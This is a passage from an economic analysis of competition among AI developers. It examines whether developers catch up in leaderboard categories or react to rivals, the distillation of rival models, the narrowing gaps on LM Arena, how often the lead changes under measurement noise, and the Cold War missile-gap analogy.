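Raman and colleagues checked for errors of this kind. Correcting for the leaderboard's reported sampling error barely changed their estimate, from 0.487 to 0.480 points of improvement per point of gap. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each, so any apparent catching up had to come from voting error. It amounted to only 0.10.

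These checks do not cover luck in training. A model can be truly weak at coding because one training run went badly, and its successor will probably be better even if the developer gives coding no special attention. More votes would measure that weakness more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

The method can also create an appearance of catching up by itself. It compares each gap with the developer's average gap in that category, and that average includes later releases. A successful release lowers the later gaps and therefore the average, which makes the gap before the release look unusually large. If ratings wandered at random and developers never caught up, a comparison over T successive releases would still give a slope of about

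3/(T + 1).

The data contain about nine changes per developer, for which the formula gives 0.3. The estimate of 0.48 is only about one and a half standard errors higher. For 2025 alone, with about five changes per developer, the formula gives 0.5 and the reported estimate is 0.455.

Some of the recovery is probably real. In a separate calculation, a model that was 10 points weaker than usual in a category had a successor that was only 3.6 points weaker. This 6.4-point recovery is about twice what the method would produce from ratings that wandered at random. The data cannot show how much of the excess comes from deliberate investment and how much from better luck in the next training run.

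### Reacting to rivals or to new methods

Raman and colleagues found no sign that developers respond to a rival's score. If they did, a stronger rival should be followed by a stronger new model, even after allowing for how good the developer's previous model was. When the best rival was 10 points stronger, the new model was 0.8 points weaker on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger.

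Allowing for general changes over time helps to separate rivalry from other causes. If computing becomes cheaper and every developer improves by the same amount in every category, the analysis removes that improvement, but it does not remove the effect of a new method that mainly helps mathematics. Such a method could raise the rival's score first and then the developer's next score, which would look like a response to the rival. The estimate shows no positive relationship despite this possible bias.

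The result concerns only where developers improve. The analysis does not directly measure whether a developer that sees a rival's high score raises its total budget, releases its model earlier or shortens its safety tests.

Accounts of particular releases also suggest that developers watch one another. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, its first reasoning model, showed rivals that the approach worked. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors redirected their efforts towards the same goal, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Meta then reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

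These are responses to evidence that a method works, and they might have happened even if o1 had not ranked first. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning models before OpenAI's release, since researchers had discussed the idea behind them for years. Arbel and Tokson are law professors who argue against the idea of an AI race with China, and they do not measure how much any developer changed its plans.

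Developers can also catch up by copying, without much new research. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If laggards learn from the leader's answers, they will improve most where the leader is furthest ahead, whether or not they care about their ranking.

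Measurement noise could help isolate the effect of rank. When two models are nearly equal, luck largely determines which one ranks first. Researchers could compare the later budgets, release dates and testing times of developers that narrowly took first place with those of developers that narrowly missed it. Since these developers would have almost equally good models and face the same market, a consistent difference would suggest that rank itself had an effect.

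This would require many close results and data that developers rarely publish. If annual budget growth varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study of 17 narrow winners and 17 narrow losers would reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more.

### A more crowded frontier

The leading models' ratings have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena fell by 53%, according to Raman and colleagues. The gap between the first and 20th fell by 61%, and the gap between the first and 50th fell by 66%.

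Some of this could be because the leaderboard lists more models. If the number of models tripled from 100 to 300 and their ratings followed the same normal distribution, the tenth-ranked model would be about 15% closer to the leader and the 50th about 25% closer. The observed changes are much larger, so growth of that size could explain only part of them.

Usage has also become less concentrated. Raman and colleagues measure this with the effective number of developers, which is the number of equally popular developers that would give the same concentration. If one developer had 80% of usage and another 20%, the effective number would be about 1.5. On OpenRouter, the effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

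A smaller gap should encourage investment if the noise stays the same. In the running example with s = 1, halving the lead from 1 to 0.5 raises each developer's investment from 0.24 to 0.35. But if customers also spread their business across more developers, being first is worth less, which discourages investment. The data do not show which effect is larger.

### How often the lead changes

With the leaders so close, first place changes hands often. Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Staggered releases can produce this many lead changes even if no developer is progressing faster than another. Suppose two developers progress at the same rate and take turns releasing models, one every seven weeks. Each release puts a different developer in front, which makes about 17 lead changes over the same period.

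Measurement error can add false changes. If ten developers release equally good models one after another, and each model keeps its first score, luck alone changes the leader

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 1.9

times on average. With 30 such models, it does so three times.

The problem is worse when an evaluator measures the same models repeatedly. Suppose one model's true score is higher than its rival's by one standard deviation of the error in their score gap. If the evaluator makes a new, independent measurement each week, the better model ranks first 84% of the time. The apparent leader changes from one week to the next with a probability of 27%, or about 14 times a year. An evaluator that adds new votes to old ones, as LM Arena does, will see fewer false changes because most of its data stays the same from week to week.

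Error can also hide a real change of leader. If the current leader had a lucky score, it may stay in first place after a better model is released. The total number of changes therefore does not show how many were real. A more useful count would include only leads larger than the error in the difference between the two scores, and would separate changes caused by new releases from those caused by revised scores for old models.

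### The missile gap

In the Cold War "missile gap" of 1957–61, the United States built more missiles while wrongly believing that it was far behind. In the running example, a developer with that belief would instead cut its investment. This may be partly because missiles can deter an attack even if the other side has more, whereas a developer in a winner-take-all race gains nothing from coming second. The comparison fits unreleased AI models better than public ones, which rivals can test.
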